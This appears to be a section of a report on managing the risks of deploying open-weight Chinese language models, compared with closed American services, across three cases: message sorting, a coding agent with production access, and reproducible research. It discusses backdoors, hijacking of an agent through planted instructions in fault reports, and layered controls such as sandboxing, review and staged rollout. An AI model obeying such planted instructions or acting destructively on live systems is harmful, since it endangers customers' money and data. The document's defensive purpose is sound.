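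An organisation may have to replace a model even if it works well. In July, the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 and of training on chips it was not authorised to obtain. The House chairmen wrote that unauthorised distillation would not by itself show that a model contained malicious code or another defect. Sanctions could still make the model difficult to keep using. Bot Mutiny reports that the chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, so a power company has more reason than a retailer to keep a replacement ready.

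### A self-hosted model that sorts customer messages

Suppose an online retailer receives 20,000 messages a day and wants Qwen to sort them into queues for billing, delivery, complaints and safety reports. The worst plausible error is that a report of an overheating battery waits for days in the delivery queue.

If 100 messages a day are safety reports, a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about five, which is too few for a useful test. The retailer should instead collect at least 300 old safety reports. If Qwen sorts all 300 correctly, the retailer can be 95% confident that the model misses no more than about 1% of similar reports, which could still mean one missed report a day.

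A simple filter could send any message containing words such as "burn" or "smoke" directly to a person. If it caught 80% of the reports that Qwen missed, about one report every five days would get past both Qwen and the filter. The retailer could also have someone read every message within 24 hours.

DoorDash uses a similar layered system to find unsafe messages. In its first version, a cheap filter cleared about 90% of messages, a language model examined the rest, and people reviewed cases that needed escalation (InfoQ, 2026).

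The retailer should run Qwen without internet access and accept only the name of one of the four queues as an answer. A backdoor could then do little more than put messages in the wrong queue. The retailer should also change customers' names and languages in some test messages to see whether Qwen sorts those messages differently.

With these controls, the retailer can reasonably use the model. The model's Chinese origin adds little risk for this task, though the retailer would need to check the rules if it also sold to the government.

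### A coding agent with access to production systems

Suppose a payments company wants an agent built on GLM-5.3 to read fault reports and repair the live systems that handle customers' money. The agent could delete records or leak passwords within seconds, and anyone who can file a fault report could try to hijack it.

Testing cannot make the agent safe enough. Even after 3,000 harmless test actions, its harm rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean up to 50 harmful actions a month if it takes 50,000 actions a month.

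The company should reject this plan, but it could still use the agent to write repairs. The agent would work on a copy of the code with invented customer data, no production passwords and no open internet access. It would submit each repair for automatic security checks and review by an engineer. A separate system that the agent could not control would then install the approved repair on a few servers first and reverse it if errors rose.

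Insecure code could still get through if both the automatic checks and the engineer missed the flaw, so the company should require a second reviewer for code that handles payments or passwords. If it wants some automatic repairs, it could let the agent request actions from a short list of reversible ones, such as restarting a failed service, and limit how often it can do so.

### A research group that must name its model exactly

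Suppose a university group studies how language models summarise medical papers, and other researchers need to know exactly which model it used. The worst plausible outcome is that the group names the wrong model when it publishes its results, or that nobody can get the same model again.

Because a provider can change the model behind a hosted service's name, the group should download an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented machines. It should record:

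- the files' hashes, where it got them and the date;
- the compression level, and any further training;
- the software version and type of chip;
- the full prompts, all settings and every output.

The organisation should keep a copy of the weights in case the developer removes them. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 16 gigabytes. A model the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 would take up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte per weight.

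Even with the same files, small rounding differences between chips can change some answers, so the group should repeat its main experiment and report how much the results vary.

If the group's conclusions depend on the model never having seen the medical papers, it should choose a fully open model such as Olmo and search its training data. Otherwise, it can use a Chinese, American or European open-weight model, as long as the licence and any rules on its funding allow this.

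### The same questions for a closed American model

Replacing a self-hosted Chinese model with a closed American service changes some of the risks, but either one can make mistakes or follow planted instructions.

| Question | Self-hosted Chinese model | Closed American service |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the data? | The organisation | The developer or a licensed host, depending on the contract |
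| Can the organisation examine the weights? | Yes, though it may miss a backdoor | No |
| Can the model change without notice? | No | Yes, unless the contract forbids it |
| Who adds filters and fixes flaws? | The organisation | Mostly the developer |
| Who is answerable under a contract? | Usually nobody | The provider |
| What could interrupt its use? | A ban or sanctions | A ban, a withdrawal, a dispute or export controls |

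Government action can also cut off an American developer's customers. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, reports that the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest products in early June because of their hacking abilities. Although the department had removed the controls by early July, foreign customers need a plan for replacing American models too. Self-hosted weights would keep working during such an interruption, but customers might not receive new versions.

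The retailer could use a closed model to sort its messages if the contract limited how long the provider kept them and barred training on them. It would have to repeat its tests whenever the model changed. The payments company should keep the same limits on its coding agent, whichever model it uses. A closed model may resist hijacking better, but one successful attack on production systems could still be disastrous. The provider would also receive the company's code.

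The research group would lose the most by switching. If it had to study a closed model, it could record the version name and dates, save every answer, and repeat some prompts at the end to look for changes. It could report which service it had tested and when, but not which weights had produced the answers.
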